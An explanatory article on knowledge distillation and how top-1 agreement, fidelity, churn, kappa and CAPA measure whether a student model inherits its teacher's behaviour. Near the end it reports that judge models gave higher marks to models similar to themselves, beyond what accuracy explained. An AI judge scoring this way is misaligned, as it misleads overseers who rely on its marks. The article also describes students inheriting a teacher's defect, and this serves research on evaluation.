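# Top-1 agreement and other measures of whether a student model has inherited its teacher's behaviour

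## Teachers, students and what it means to inherit behaviour

Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to get a small model that does the work of a large one and is cheaper to run. Rich Caruana and collaborators had earlier compressed a large collection of models into a single small one. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) then gave the method its name and its usual form. Developers of language models now rely on it heavily. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model whose worked solutions were used to train much smaller models.

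People often say that a student model has "inherited" its teacher's behaviour. The simplest test is top-1 agreement, the share of cases in which both models give the same most likely answer. High agreement is better evidence for some meanings of "inherited" than for others.

### From scores to a first-ranked answer

A classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. For each input it computes one number per class, and a larger number means more support for that class. These raw scores are the logits. They can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

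$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of answer $k$ and $p_k$ is its probability. The probabilities are positive, sum to one, and have the same order as the logits. The first-ranked (or top-1) answer is the one with the highest probability, and so the highest logit.

A language model does the same calculation for each token it writes. Its input is all the text so far, and its classes are the tokens of a fixed vocabulary (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks). It scores every token as the possible next one, a selection rule picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-support agent has only four possible next tokens. The last two columns below show the effect of first dividing every logit by a number $\tau$, the temperature.

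| Next token | Logit | Probability | With τ = 0.5 | With τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lookup_order | 2.5 | 0.637 | 0.869 | 0.453 |
| escalate_case | 1.35 | 0.202 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| ask_clarify | 1.0 | 0.142 | 0.043 | 0.214 |
| deny_request | −1.0 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.079 |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token and a high one spreads it out, but neither changes the ranking. "Look up the order" therefore comes first in every column.

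Under greedy decoding, a model always outputs its first-ranked token, but under sampling it draws a token at random according to the probabilities. This agent would therefore do something other than look up the order about 36% of the time. Two identical copies of it, sampling independently at the ordinary temperature of 1, would pick the same token only about 47% of the time. Their first-ranked tokens would still always match, which is a good reason to compare rankings rather than samples.

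### How distillation trains the student

Ordinary training gives a model only the correct label for each input, while a teacher can also give probabilities for the wrong answers. In an example from Fang and colleagues, a teacher given a picture of a cat assigns probabilities of 0.72 to cat, 0.20 to fox, 0.06 to dog and 0.02 to rabbit. Unlike the label "cat", these probabilities indicate that this particular cat looks rather like a fox. Hinton and colleagues argued that such relative probabilities among the wrong answers reveal a lot about how a model generalises.

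A confident teacher gives wrong answers probabilities so close to zero that they barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues describe a handwritten 2 that the teacher gives a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7. For another 2, these might be reversed. Raising the temperature makes such differences easier to see. At $\tau = 4$, ignoring the other digits, the two probabilities become roughly 3% and 0.5%. The student trains at the same raised temperature and returns to $\tau = 1$ afterwards.

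The quantity that training tries to make small, the loss, usually combines the true label with the teacher's probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,H(y,\,p_S) \;+\; \alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_T^{\tau}\,\|\,p_S^{\tau}\right)$$

The term $H(y, p_S)$ is the usual penalty for giving the correct label $y$ a low probability. The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities $p_S$ are from the teacher's $p_T$, both at temperature $\tau$, and is zero only when they match. The weight $\alpha$ sets the teacher's influence relative to the labels. Raising the temperature shrinks the KL term's gradient by a factor of about $1/\tau^2$, so the loss multiplies that term by $\tau^2$ to compensate. For a language model, training computes the KL term at each token position and sums the results.

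All of this needs access to the teacher's probabilities. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, a proprietary teacher returns only text. The standard method for training on text comes from machine translation. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) trained a large translation model, collected its best translation of each training sentence, and then trained a small model on those translations in the ordinary way, as though they were the originals. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality.

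A teacher's text gives much less information about the teacher than its probabilities do. When Kim and Rush translated between German and English by taking the most likely next word at each step, the teacher gave the resulting translation an average probability of only 1.3%. A student that sees one translation per sentence gets no direct information about how the teacher spread the other 98.7% over the alternatives.

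### A copied mistake

Accuracy is how often a model's first-ranked answer is correct. Fidelity is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's, whether or not the teacher is right. The two are easy to confuse when the teacher is good, but the difference is clearer when the teacher is reliably wrong about something.

In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) trained a small language model as the teacher on Shakespeare, with every "the" in the text replaced by "tha". They then distilled students from it with different values of $\alpha$, and trained a control model without this teacher. They gave all the models clean prompts containing "th" and counted the completions. The figures for the students and the control are averages over ten training runs.

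| Model | "tha" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 454 | 285 |
| Student, α = 0.9 | 436 | 344 |
| Student, α = 0.5 | 199 | 583 |
| Student, α = 0.1 | 106 | 676 |
| Control | 106 | 665 |

If "the" is the correct completion, the student that relied most on its teacher is much less accurate than the control but much more faithful to its teacher, because the same completions lower accuracy and raise faithfulness. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the student does not reproduce the mistake at all, at least in these counts.

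A distilled student is also sometimes more accurate than its teacher, which means its fidelity is imperfect. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) points out that a student that matched its teacher perfectly could never outperform it.

This matters when reading the classic results, because many of them are about accuracy. In the experiment that did most to popularise distillation, Hinton and colleagues trained a large network to recognise handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained in the normal way and 74 when the teacher's probabilities were added as a target. The improvement is impressive, but the error counts don't show whether the student went wrong on the same images as its teacher. The two networks could have given different answers on as few as 7 of the 10,000 test images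 or as many as 141.

### Three claims in one

The sentence "the student inherited the teacher's behaviour" can assert any of the following:

- The two models give the same outputs on the inputs that somebody tested.
- They would also give the same outputs on other inputs.
- They do so because of the teacher.

Top-1 agreement counts how often the student and teacher rank the same answer first on the tested inputs. That count is enough to show how well their first-ranked answers match on those inputs, but it does not measure anything below first place. If the teacher ranked "fox" second and the student ranked "rabbit" second, top-1 agreement would be unchanged.

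Matching on other inputs is a prediction, and it is closer to what Hinton and colleagues had in mind when they introduced distillation. They proposed thinking of a model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, separate from the weights that implement it, and such a mapping covers inputs that nobody has tried. They tested this by removing every 3 from the images used for distillation, so that the student never saw one. It still got 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set right. Most of its errors came from a single badly set constant added to the logit for "3", and after they raised that constant the student got 98.6% right.

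The teacher's probabilities for other digits had evidently carried information about what a 3 looks like. The result is slightly weaker as evidence of inheritance because the experimenters chose the correction by its performance on the test set and scored the student against the true labels rather than the teacher, though the teacher made so few errors that the second point hardly matters. The experiment shows that a match can extend well beyond the training inputs, although 3s are still fairly similar to other handwritten digits. A student distilled on only 7s and 8s got 47.3% of the test images wrong, and 13.2% after a similar correction.

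The causal claim is the hardest to support, because models can agree without either having influenced the other. Models trained towards the same correct answers agree on a great deal, and the better they are, the more they agree. Attributing agreement to the teacher therefore requires knowing how much there would have been without it. Stanton and colleagues distil a second student by an identical procedure from an independently trained teacher, and check whether the original student is closer to the original teacher than the second student is. Mason-Williams and colleagues use two controls. One is a model trained independently from the same starting weights as the teacher, with the data in a different order. The other is distilled from a dummy teacher that gives every answer the same probability. They count the result as transfer only if the real student is significantly closer to the teacher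 than both controls are.

The "tha" experiment shows why such a baseline is necessary. The control wrote "tha" 106 times without the faulty teacher's influence, so the most faithful student's 436 completions should be compared with 106, not zero. The student with $\alpha = 0.5$ preferred "the" by almost three to one while its teacher preferred "tha", so comparing only their preferred completions on these prompts would show a mismatch. Yet this student wrote "tha" nearly twice as often as the control, so the teacher had clearly influenced it. A teacher can therefore influence a student even when their agreement is low, and high agreement does not by itself show that it did.

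### Who needs the answer

People who compress models usually care most about whether the student matches its teacher on ordinary inputs. Large models are slow and expensive to run, so a smaller one is worth having if users will not notice the change. Fang and colleagues describe a student with 8 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers) that predicts where in a cell a protein is found. Its two teachers have 650 million and 1.2 billion parameters. The student's accuracy is 0.75, compared with 0.81 and 0.80 for the teachers. A laboratory can use these figures to decide whether the loss is tolerable, but not to identify the proteins on which the student and its teachers will give different answers. The laboratory has little practical reason to care why the models agree where they do.

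An engineer may want the student to inherit more than correct answers. Stanton and colleagues mention calibration, which means that a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right, and robustness to disturbed inputs. Researchers have often established these properties for the large model and would prefer not to repeat the work for the small one. Whether they can safely skip it depends on the student's fidelity to the teacher, including on inputs outside the original test.

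A developer concerned with safety may want to know whether a teacher's tested safeguards survived distillation, or whether the student inherited a defect unnoticed, which is the danger Mason-Williams and colleagues warn of based on their experiment. An overall agreement score can easily miss either one. If a behaviour shows up on one prompt in a thousand, getting it completely wrong lowers the student's score by only a tenth of a percentage point. The source of a fault also matters, because a fault that came from the teacher may well reappear if the developer distils from the same teacher again.

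Finally, some people suspect that someone has derived a model from theirs. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes the worry that anyone who can query a frontier model through its programming interface can reproduce a substantial part of its capability for a fraction of the original training cost. To support such a suspicion, the accuser has to show that the suspect model's behaviour came from the teacher. Agreement on ordinary questions is weak evidence, since any two strong models will agree on most of them. A shared oddity like "tha" would be much stronger evidence, because a model with no connection to the teacher would seldom produce it. But the accuser would also struggle to run the proper comparison, because a control student has to resemble the suspect model in everything except the teacher, and an outsider rarely knows what else went into the suspect's training.

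## How top-1 agreement is defined and computed

Stanton and colleagues write top-1 agreement as an average over $n$ inputs:

$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left\{\arg\max_k\, p_{T,k}(x_i) = \arg\max_k\, p_{S,k}(x_i)\right\}$$

Here $p_{T,k}(x_i)$ is the probability the teacher assigns to answer $k$ on input $x_i$, and $p_{S,k}(x_i)$ is the student's. Arg max returns the answer with the highest probability. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. Disagreement is one minus agreement.

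Suppose that a teacher and a student sort five pictures into cats, foxes and dogs, with these invented probabilities:

| Picture | Correct answer | Teacher (cat / fox / dog) | Student (cat / fox / dog) | Ranked first (teacher, student) | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 0.72 / 0.20 / 0.08 | 0.55 / 0.15 / 0.30 | cat, cat | 1 |
| 2 | fox | 0.60 / 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.48 / 0.42 / 0.10 | cat, cat | 1 |
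| 3 | dog | 0.05 / 0.10 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.32 / 0.38 | dog, dog | 1 |
| 4 | cat | 0.45 / 0.44 / 0.11 | 0.44 / 0.45 / 0.11 | cat, fox | 0 |
| 5 | cat | 0.10 / 0.30 / 0.60 | 0.20 / 0.70 / 0.10 | dog, fox | 0 |

Agreement is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 60%, and disagreement is 40%. The calculation doesn't use the correct answers, which give the teacher an accuracy of 60% and the student 40%. On picture 2 both models make the same mistake, and this counts as a match. The size of the probabilities doesn't matter either. The models disagree on picture 4, where the probabilities differ by only 0.01, and agree on picture 3, where the teacher's confidence is fairly high and the student's is close to chance. Swapping the two models leaves the result unchanged, so agreement alone cannot show which model learned from which.

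### One count, many names

Several fields use this count, often under their own names for it. An early example comes from rule extraction. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1995) built decision trees, which are readable flowcharts of simple tests, to imitate neural networks. They used "fidelity" to mean the percentage of test examples that a tree classified the same way as its network. Fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9% across four tasks.

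Their heart-disease results show how much fidelity can differ from accuracy. The network was right on 84.5% of the examples and the tree on 81.8%, but the two agreed on 94.1%. The tree was wrong on 18.2% of the examples but differed from the network on only 5.9%, so it repeated the network's wrong answer on at least 12.3%. On a DNA-sequence task, both models were more accurate (90.6% and 87.6%) but agreed less often (85.7%).

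The term "disagreement" goes back at least to *Co-Validation* (Madani, Pennock and Flake, 2004). *Co-Validation* used unlabelled data to estimate error, by counting how often two independently trained models classified it differently.

Engineers who replace a model with a newer version call the same quantity churn. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the expected percentage of inputs on which the two versions predict different classes. Churn can vary widely for the same pair of accuracies. If the old version is right 90% of the time and the new one 91%, the new version may have corrected 1% of the answers and changed nothing else, for a churn of 1%, or it may have corrected 10% and spoiled 9%, for a churn of 19%. Higher churn makes the improvement more expensive to confirm, because an engineer needs to label about 10 of the changed answers when churn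 is 1% but almost 1,000 when it is 19%.

In model extraction, an attacker queries somebody else's model to build a copy. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reports the attacker's success as "extraction accuracy", which measures how often the copy agrees with the target model, whether or not the target is correct. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) uses clearer terms. "Task accuracy" is how often the copy is right, and "fidelity" is how often its first-ranked answer matches the target's on inputs from a chosen distribution. A copy that matches the target on every possible input is "functionally equivalent".

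*Beyond Preserved Accuracy* (2021) introduced "label loyalty" for compressed language models, which is accuracy calculated with the teacher's predictions in place of the correct labels. *Distilling the Knowledge of Romanian BERTs Using Multiple Teachers* (2021) reports a label loyalty of 89.75% for its best student. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, prefers the term "flip rate" for the disagreement between a model and its compressed copy. Dutta and colleagues use "flips" more narrowly, for answers that change between right and wrong. In the table above, picture 4 is a flip in both senses, but picture 5 is a flip only in Felicio's, because the two models give different wrong answers.

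The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) collects many of these names and adds two more, "jitter" and "Hamming prediction difference". It sorts comparisons of outputs by how much information each one requires. The crudest method compares two accuracy scores. Disagreement requires both models' first-ranked answers, some finer measures require all the probabilities, and others require access to the models' internals.

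### Why it is popular

Klabunde and colleagues attribute the popularity of disagreement to its simplicity and interpretability. An agreement of 86% means that replacing the teacher with the student would change the first-ranked answer on 14 of every 100 such inputs. By contrast, in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, a study of models whose weights take up fewer bits than the originals, Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) point out that the size of a KL divergence is hard to interpret without experience of the vocabulary and distributions in question.

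Top-1 agreement can be computed without knowing the correct answers, so an engineer can compare two classifiers on a billion unlabelled examples, as Cormier and colleagues describe. It also doesn't require weights or probabilities, so it works on a black box that returns only an answer. If a service samples its answers, however, the one it returns may not be the model's first-ranked answer. The evaluator then has to switch sampling off or, if the service does not allow that, ask several times and take the most frequent answer.

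Top-1 agreement compares only two models at a time, which can mislead someone who trains several students. If ten students each disagree with their teacher on a different 5% of inputs, each matches it on 95% of inputs, but all ten match it on only half. For groups of models, Klabunde and colleagues list separate measures such as ambiguity, the share of inputs on which at least two models in the group disagree.

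### Choosing the inputs

Agreement between the same two models can vary greatly with the inputs used to measure it. Tramèr and colleagues computed it on ordinary test data and on inputs drawn uniformly from everything the model could accept. They found 10,000 uniform inputs enough for a stable estimate. If the inputs are photographs, almost every uniform draw looks like static, so two models that agree on ordinary photographs may agree much less on uniform draws. For Jagielski and colleagues, the choice of test data depends on the purpose. Somebody who wants a copy with the same mistakes should test on natural data, while an attacker looking for inputs that fool the target should test on slightly altered data.

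Testing a sample of inputs cannot show that two models agree on every input. Jagielski and colleagues describe small networks that return zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs. If each input feature has 256 possible values, a two-layer network nine units wide can be built to return a nonzero value on at most one input in about 17 million. On almost any random test set, it would agree perfectly with a model that always returns zero. Having both models' weights does not make full agreement easy to check in general, because deciding whether two networks agree on all inputs is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case.

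Agreement can be measured on training data or held-out data. A distilled student has already seen the teacher's answers on its training inputs, so agreement there mostly shows how well the student fitted those answers. It is still worth reporting, because comparing it with held-out agreement helps to locate a failure. If a student matches its teacher on the distillation data but not on new inputs, Stanton and colleagues suspect that the data did not fully determine the teacher's behaviour. If the student does not match even on the distillation data, they suspect that the optimisation is at fault.

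A student can match its teacher very closely on new inputs, at least in an easy case. Stanton and colleagues trained a small digit-recognition network on only 200 images, reaching about 85% accuracy, then distilled it into a student with the same architecture. With enough distillation images, the student agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of the test set.

An input can also be new to the student but not to the teacher. In another experiment, Stanton and colleagues distilled some students on the teacher's training images and others on images held out from the teacher. The students distilled on the teacher's training images were more accurate but had lower fidelity. A report of "held-out" agreement should therefore specify which model had not seen the data.

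### Scoring language models

A language model's ranking of next tokens depends on the text so far, so a fair comparison has to give both models the same text. Teacher forcing does this. The evaluator takes a fixed text, has each model predict every token from the actual tokens before it, and averages the indicator over all positions. A wrong prediction at one position doesn't affect the next. Fang and colleagues describe the same setup in training, where the student usually predicts from a reference text rather than from its own earlier tokens.

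Under free generation, each model continues from its own output. Suppose the teacher writes "The parcel left on Monday." and the student writes "The parcel has left on Monday.", and treat each word and the full stop as a token. Comparing the teacher's six tokens with the student's first six gives two matches, because the extra word shifts every later token by one position. Under teacher forcing, the student predicts each token from the teacher's preceding tokens. Its preference for "has" then causes one mismatch, and if it ranks the teacher's remaining tokens first, agreement is five out of six. *Divergent Token Metrics* (2023) gives two measures for greedy completions, the share of tokens that diverge and the position of the first one that does.

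The fixed text can come from people, the teacher or the student. Felicio mostly uses text that the teacher, the uncompressed model, generated with greedy decoding. Except in exact ties, the teacher's top-ranked token is always the next token in such text, so top-1 agreement is the student's accuracy at predicting the next token.

On human text, a student can agree with its teacher and still mispredict the next token. *ALRA* (2026) reports a teacher whose first-ranked token was the actual next one at only 53% of positions, in a sample of about 3.9 million tokens. A student that agreed perfectly with that teacher would also be right only 53% of the time. Human text still has practical advantages. Felicio needed it for base models, which are not trained to follow instructions and tend to repeat themselves under greedy decoding. Human text also lets an evaluator score every model on the same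 tokens.

Prefixes written by the student test agreement in the situations the student will reach in use, including after its own mistakes. *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) describes training with both real and student-written text. In the first method, the teacher and student predict from real text. In the second, the student samples a continuation and the teacher evaluates it token by token. An evaluator can measure a finished student's agreement either way, and there is no reason to expect the two scores to be equal.

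Top-1 agreement also depends on the kind of text. Felicio notes that most tokens in worked answers to school mathematics problems are nearly certain, while the uncertainty in natural text is more spread out. The same two models will therefore probably agree more often on the mathematics.

All of this assumes that answer $k$ is the same answer for both models. Klabunde and colleagues state this assumption explicitly for classifiers, but it fails for language models with different tokenizers. One model may split "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", and another into "unhapp" and "iness", so both could be about to write the same word and still differ on the next token. Felicio's smaller comparison models avoid this problem because they share the larger model's tokenizer.

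An evaluator can compare token sequences of different lengths only at the positions where they align. In *Distilling Sequential Computation in Transformer Language Models*, Lan, Yang and colleagues (2026) shortened a model's input by merging common phrases of two to four tokens into single units, then compared its predictions with those it made from the full input. The first-ranked tokens matched at 69.6% to 79.2% of the aligned positions, depending on the model. Lan and colleagues call this "top-1 accuracy", though it doesn't measure whether the predictions are correct. For the model with the highest score, merging removed 37.8% of the tokens, so the score covers only the other 62.2% of positions. The excluded positions are inside common phrases, where the next token is probably easier to predict.

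Comparing whole answers avoids dependence on the tokenizer. The evaluator extracts the final number or chosen option from each output and checks whether they match, using a rule to decide whether "0.5" and "1/2" are the same. A whole-answer score measures something different from a token score, because two solutions with almost no sentences in common can reach the same number, and a single "not" can reverse an answer while every other token matches. The exception is tests where each answer is a single token, as in Helcig and colleagues' use of the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro.

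### Ties, reruns and sampling error

Many language models run in bf16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant decimal digits. Between 16 and 32 it can represent only multiples of 0.125, so logits of 20.03 and 19.98 both become 20. The top two tokens are then tied, and the software picks one by an arbitrary rule, such as taking the lower token number. Felicio found exact ties at 0.15% to 6.21% of greedy steps, with a median of 1.16%.

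Ties at that median rate hardly matter for a student with 86% agreement, but they could explain much of the remaining disagreement for a compressed copy with 99% agreement. Felicio found that ties account for most of the flips when the changes to the model are smallest. To address this, Felicio computed the final layer, which produces the logits, in 32-bit precision.

Disagreement between training runs of the same model is a useful point of comparison. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained the same image classifier several times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Every run was about 92% accurate, but two runs with different starting weights and a different order of training data disagreed on about 8% of the test images. When the starting weights and data order were the same, disagreement fell to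 zero on ordinary processors but was still 3.7% on graphics processors, which do not reproduce their calculations exactly.

For that classifier, a student with 96% agreement would be about as close to its teacher as a careful rerun of the teacher's training. A distilled student can score higher because it learns from the teacher's answers, which a rerun doesn't use. The digit-recognition student above had more than 99% agreement with its teacher.

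Even with everything else fixed, a finite sample gives an uncertain score. For $n$ independent inputs and an observed agreement $\hat a$, the usual 95% interval is

$$\hat a \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n}}$$

With 86% agreement on 1,000 inputs, the margin is about 2.2 percentage points, so the interval runs from roughly 83.8% to 88.2%. Halving the margin takes four times as many inputs. The formula is unreliable near 100% agreement. If the models agree on all 1,000 inputs, it gives a margin of zero, even though the true disagreement rate could still be about 0.3%.

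A better way to compare two students is to test both on the same inputs and count only those where exactly one matches the teacher. Cormier and colleagues give a table for comparing two classifiers this way, and the same arithmetic applies to students. Out of 100 such inputs, the better student must match the teacher on at least 59 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

Tokens from one text are not independent, because a difficult passage can produce several disagreements close together. Felicio found such clusters when comparing large models with smaller or compressed ones. If the 1,000 predictions come from 20 texts of 50 tokens each, and the indicators within a text have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times as large as it would be for independent tokens, and the margin grows from 2.2 points to about 5.2. An evaluator can allow for this by resampling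 whole texts, rather than single tokens, when estimating the interval.

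## Correcting agreement for accuracy and chance

Accurate models agree often even if neither has influenced the other. Chance-corrected measures subtract an estimate of the agreement that the two models' accuracies alone would produce.

### How accuracy limits agreement

Let $a$ be the teacher's accuracy and $b$ the student's. The teacher is wrong on a share $1-a$ of the inputs and the student on a share $1-b$. Even if they never go wrong on the same input, both are right on the remaining $a+b-1$, and there they agree. There is an upper limit too, because a more accurate model must be right on some inputs where the other is wrong. So

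$$\max(0,\;a+b-1)\;\le\;\text{agreement}\;\le\;1-|a-b|$$

A teacher with 95% accuracy and a student with 80% must agree on between 75% and 85% of inputs. Agreement of 84% would be close to the highest this student could reach without becoming more accurate.

To see where unrelated models fall in this range, suppose that their errors are independent, meaning that one model's mistake on an input doesn't change the odds that the other makes one. Both are then right with probability $ab$ and both wrong with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$. If there are ten classes and wrong answers spread evenly over the nine incorrect ones, two wrong models give the same answer one time in nine. For pairs of equally accurate models, this gives:

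| Accuracy of both models | Lowest possible agreement | Agreement if errors are independent | Right together or wrong together if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | 32.5% | 50.5% |
| 75% | 50% | 56.9% | 62.5% |
| 95% | 90% | 90.3% | 90.5% |

If teacher and student are both 95% accurate, they must agree on at least 90% of inputs. Independent models would agree only slightly more often than that, so any sign of influence must appear between 90% and 100% agreement.

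The usual correction divides the excess over chance by the largest excess possible:

$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{\text{observed}-\text{expected}}{1-\text{expected}}$$

The corrected score is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance rate, and negative below that rate. It can rank pairs of models in the opposite order from raw agreement. Two models that are each 95% accurate and agree on 93% of inputs score 0.28, while two that are each 75% accurate and agree on 80% score 0.54.

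### Kappa, error consistency and CAPA

The best-known version is Cohen's kappa, introduced in 1960 for human raters who sort items into categories. Its observed term is the share of items that both raters label the same, which for two models is top-1 agreement. Its expected term depends on how often each rater uses each label. If each rater labels 30% of the pictures "cat", they would both do so by chance on 30% × 30% = 9% of them, and adding up these products over all the labels gives the expected agreement.

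Kappa doesn't use the correct answers, so it can't correct for accuracy. If a test has ten equally common classes and the models use each label equally often, the agreement kappa expects by chance is 10%, however accurate the models are. Two 90%-accurate models with independent errors would agree on 81.1% of the test and get a kappa of 0.79, which looks like strong evidence of a connection.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, studied whether image-recognition networks and people make mistakes on the same pictures. They applied kappa to each model's record of right and wrong answers instead of to its labels, and called the result error consistency. The observed term is the share of inputs on which the models are both right or both wrong, and the expected term is $ab+(1-a)(1-b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the models' accuracies. If one model calls a cat a fox and the other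 calls it a dog, that counts as a match, since both are wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted different mistakes to count as disagreement. They also wanted to use the models' probabilities. Their measure is chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. It has a discrete form for cases where only the first-ranked answers are available, which amounts to top-1 agreement with a correction for accuracy. With $K$ possible answers, the terms are:

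| Measure | Observed | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Same label | Sum over labels of the product of the two models' label frequencies |
| Error consistency | Both right or both wrong | $ab+(1-a)(1-b)$ |
| Discrete CAPA | Same label | $ab+\dfrac{(1-a)(1-b)}{K-1}$ |

For example, two models might each be 90% accurate on a ten-class task. If they are both right or both wrong on 85% of inputs, the share expected by chance is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and error consistency is 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17. If instead they give the same label on 85% of inputs, the share expected by chance is 0.81 + 0.01/9 ≈ 0.811, and discrete CAPA is 0.039/0.189, or about 0.21.

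One reason for the difference is that two models are slightly less likely to match labels by chance than to match in correctness. The second is that one 85% figure measures how often the models give the same label, while the other measures how often they are right or wrong together. In the latter case, both models are right on 82.5% of inputs and both are wrong on 2.5%. If they give the same wrong answer every time both are wrong, they share a label on 85% of inputs and CAPA is 0.21. If they never do, they share a label on only 82.5% and CAPA falls to 0.07. Error consistency is 0.17 in both cases. This distinction matters a lot for measuring inheritance, because a student that copies its teacher's mistakes should give the same wrong answers.

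In the full form of CAPA, the observed term is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each sampled one from its own probabilities. The expected term replaces each model's accuracy with the average probability it gives to the correct answer. Goel and colleagues compare a pair of models with probabilities of (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) to a pair with (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49). Only the models in the second pair share a first choice, but CAPA's observed term is almost the same for both pairs, at about 0.50 and 0.51.

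This makes the full form awkward as a test of copying, because a perfect copy can get a low score. Suppose a model always assigns probability 0.7 to the correct option and 0.1 to each of three wrong options. Two random answers from it match with probability 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, and the expected term is also 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52, so an exact duplicate of this model would get a CAPA of zero. Under the discrete form, the duplicate scores 1 as long as the model makes some mistakes.

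Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, consider two equally accurate models, where the second copies the first's result on some share of inputs and is right or wrong independently on the rest. They prove that error consistency equals the share copied. A student would therefore get the score of 0.17 above if it copied its teacher's result on one input in six and ignored it on the rest, though other processes could produce the same score.

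### Leaving out the correct answers

In the worked case, both models are right on 82.5% of the inputs, which is weak evidence about whether one learned from the other. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) study whether groups of models fail together, using a measure that excludes such inputs. Their measure, correlated wrong-answer agreement (CWA), is the share of inputs on which both models chose the same wrong answer, out of those on which at least one model was wrong.

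In the worked case, at least one model is wrong on 17.5% of inputs. If both choose the same wrong answer on 2.5% of inputs, CWA is 2.5/17.5, or 14%. Independent models that spread their wrong answers evenly would have a CWA of about 0.6%. If nine easy questions, which both models get right, were added for every question already in the test, top-1 agreement would rise from 85% to 98.5% and error consistency from 0.17 to 0.24, but CWA would stay at 14%.

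CWA is also the product of two rates that are useful separately. Joint failure is how often both models are wrong, given that at least one is. Error agreement is how often they give the same wrong answer, given that both are wrong. In the worked case these rates are 14% and 100%, which would suggest that the two models rarely fail on the same inputs but give the same wrong answer when they do.

These measures use a smaller sample. In this example, a test with 1,000 inputs leaves 175 for CWA and only 25 for error agreement. Tieman and Markou recover some information by having each of their 38 models answer every question five times and comparing all 25 pairings of two models' answers.

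### Unrelated models that make the same mistakes

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study what happens when one language model supervises another. Some of their results affect how to interpret a positive score.

Goel and colleagues took 130 models from a public leaderboard, grouped them by accuracy, and compared each with models in the same group from other developers. This kept distillation and continued training by the same developer from distorting the result. CAPA rose strongly with accuracy, so the more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after the correction. A CAPA well above zero is therefore normal for two strong models from different developers, and the level that would count as suspicious is higher for strong models than for weak ones. The researchers don't know why CAPA rises with accuracy. The models' answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, and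 the trend was steeper for models trained to follow instructions.

In another experiment, nine judge models marked other models' written answers to 8,707 exam questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that were similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between mark and CAPA. Some of the higher marks were deserved, since good models resemble good judges, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). A similar bias is likely when a language model judges whether a student's answers are as good as its teacher's, if the judge is related to either of them.

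In their last experiment, they trained strong students on the answers of weaker teachers, with 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The students improved by 7.4 percentage points on average, from 75.1%. They gained more on tasks where they had been less similar to the teacher before training (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap). So a student that already agrees with its teacher has less to learn from it, and its high agreement afterwards would show little about what the training did. Measuring agreement before training as well as after would help to separate the agreement that training produced from the agreement that was already there.

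### When the assumptions fail

CAPA's expected term assumes that wrong answers spread evenly over the incorrect options, but some incorrect options are more tempting than others. On the multiple-choice benchmarks that Tieman and Markou used, the wrong answers of two different models coincided up to 3.2 times as often as an even spread would predict. This hardly matters for accurate models. In the worked case, using 3.2 times the even rate lowers CAPA from 0.21 to 0.20. It matters more for weak models, which are often wrong on the same question. At that rate, two independent models with 55% accuracy would get a CAPA of about 0.07 instead of zero.

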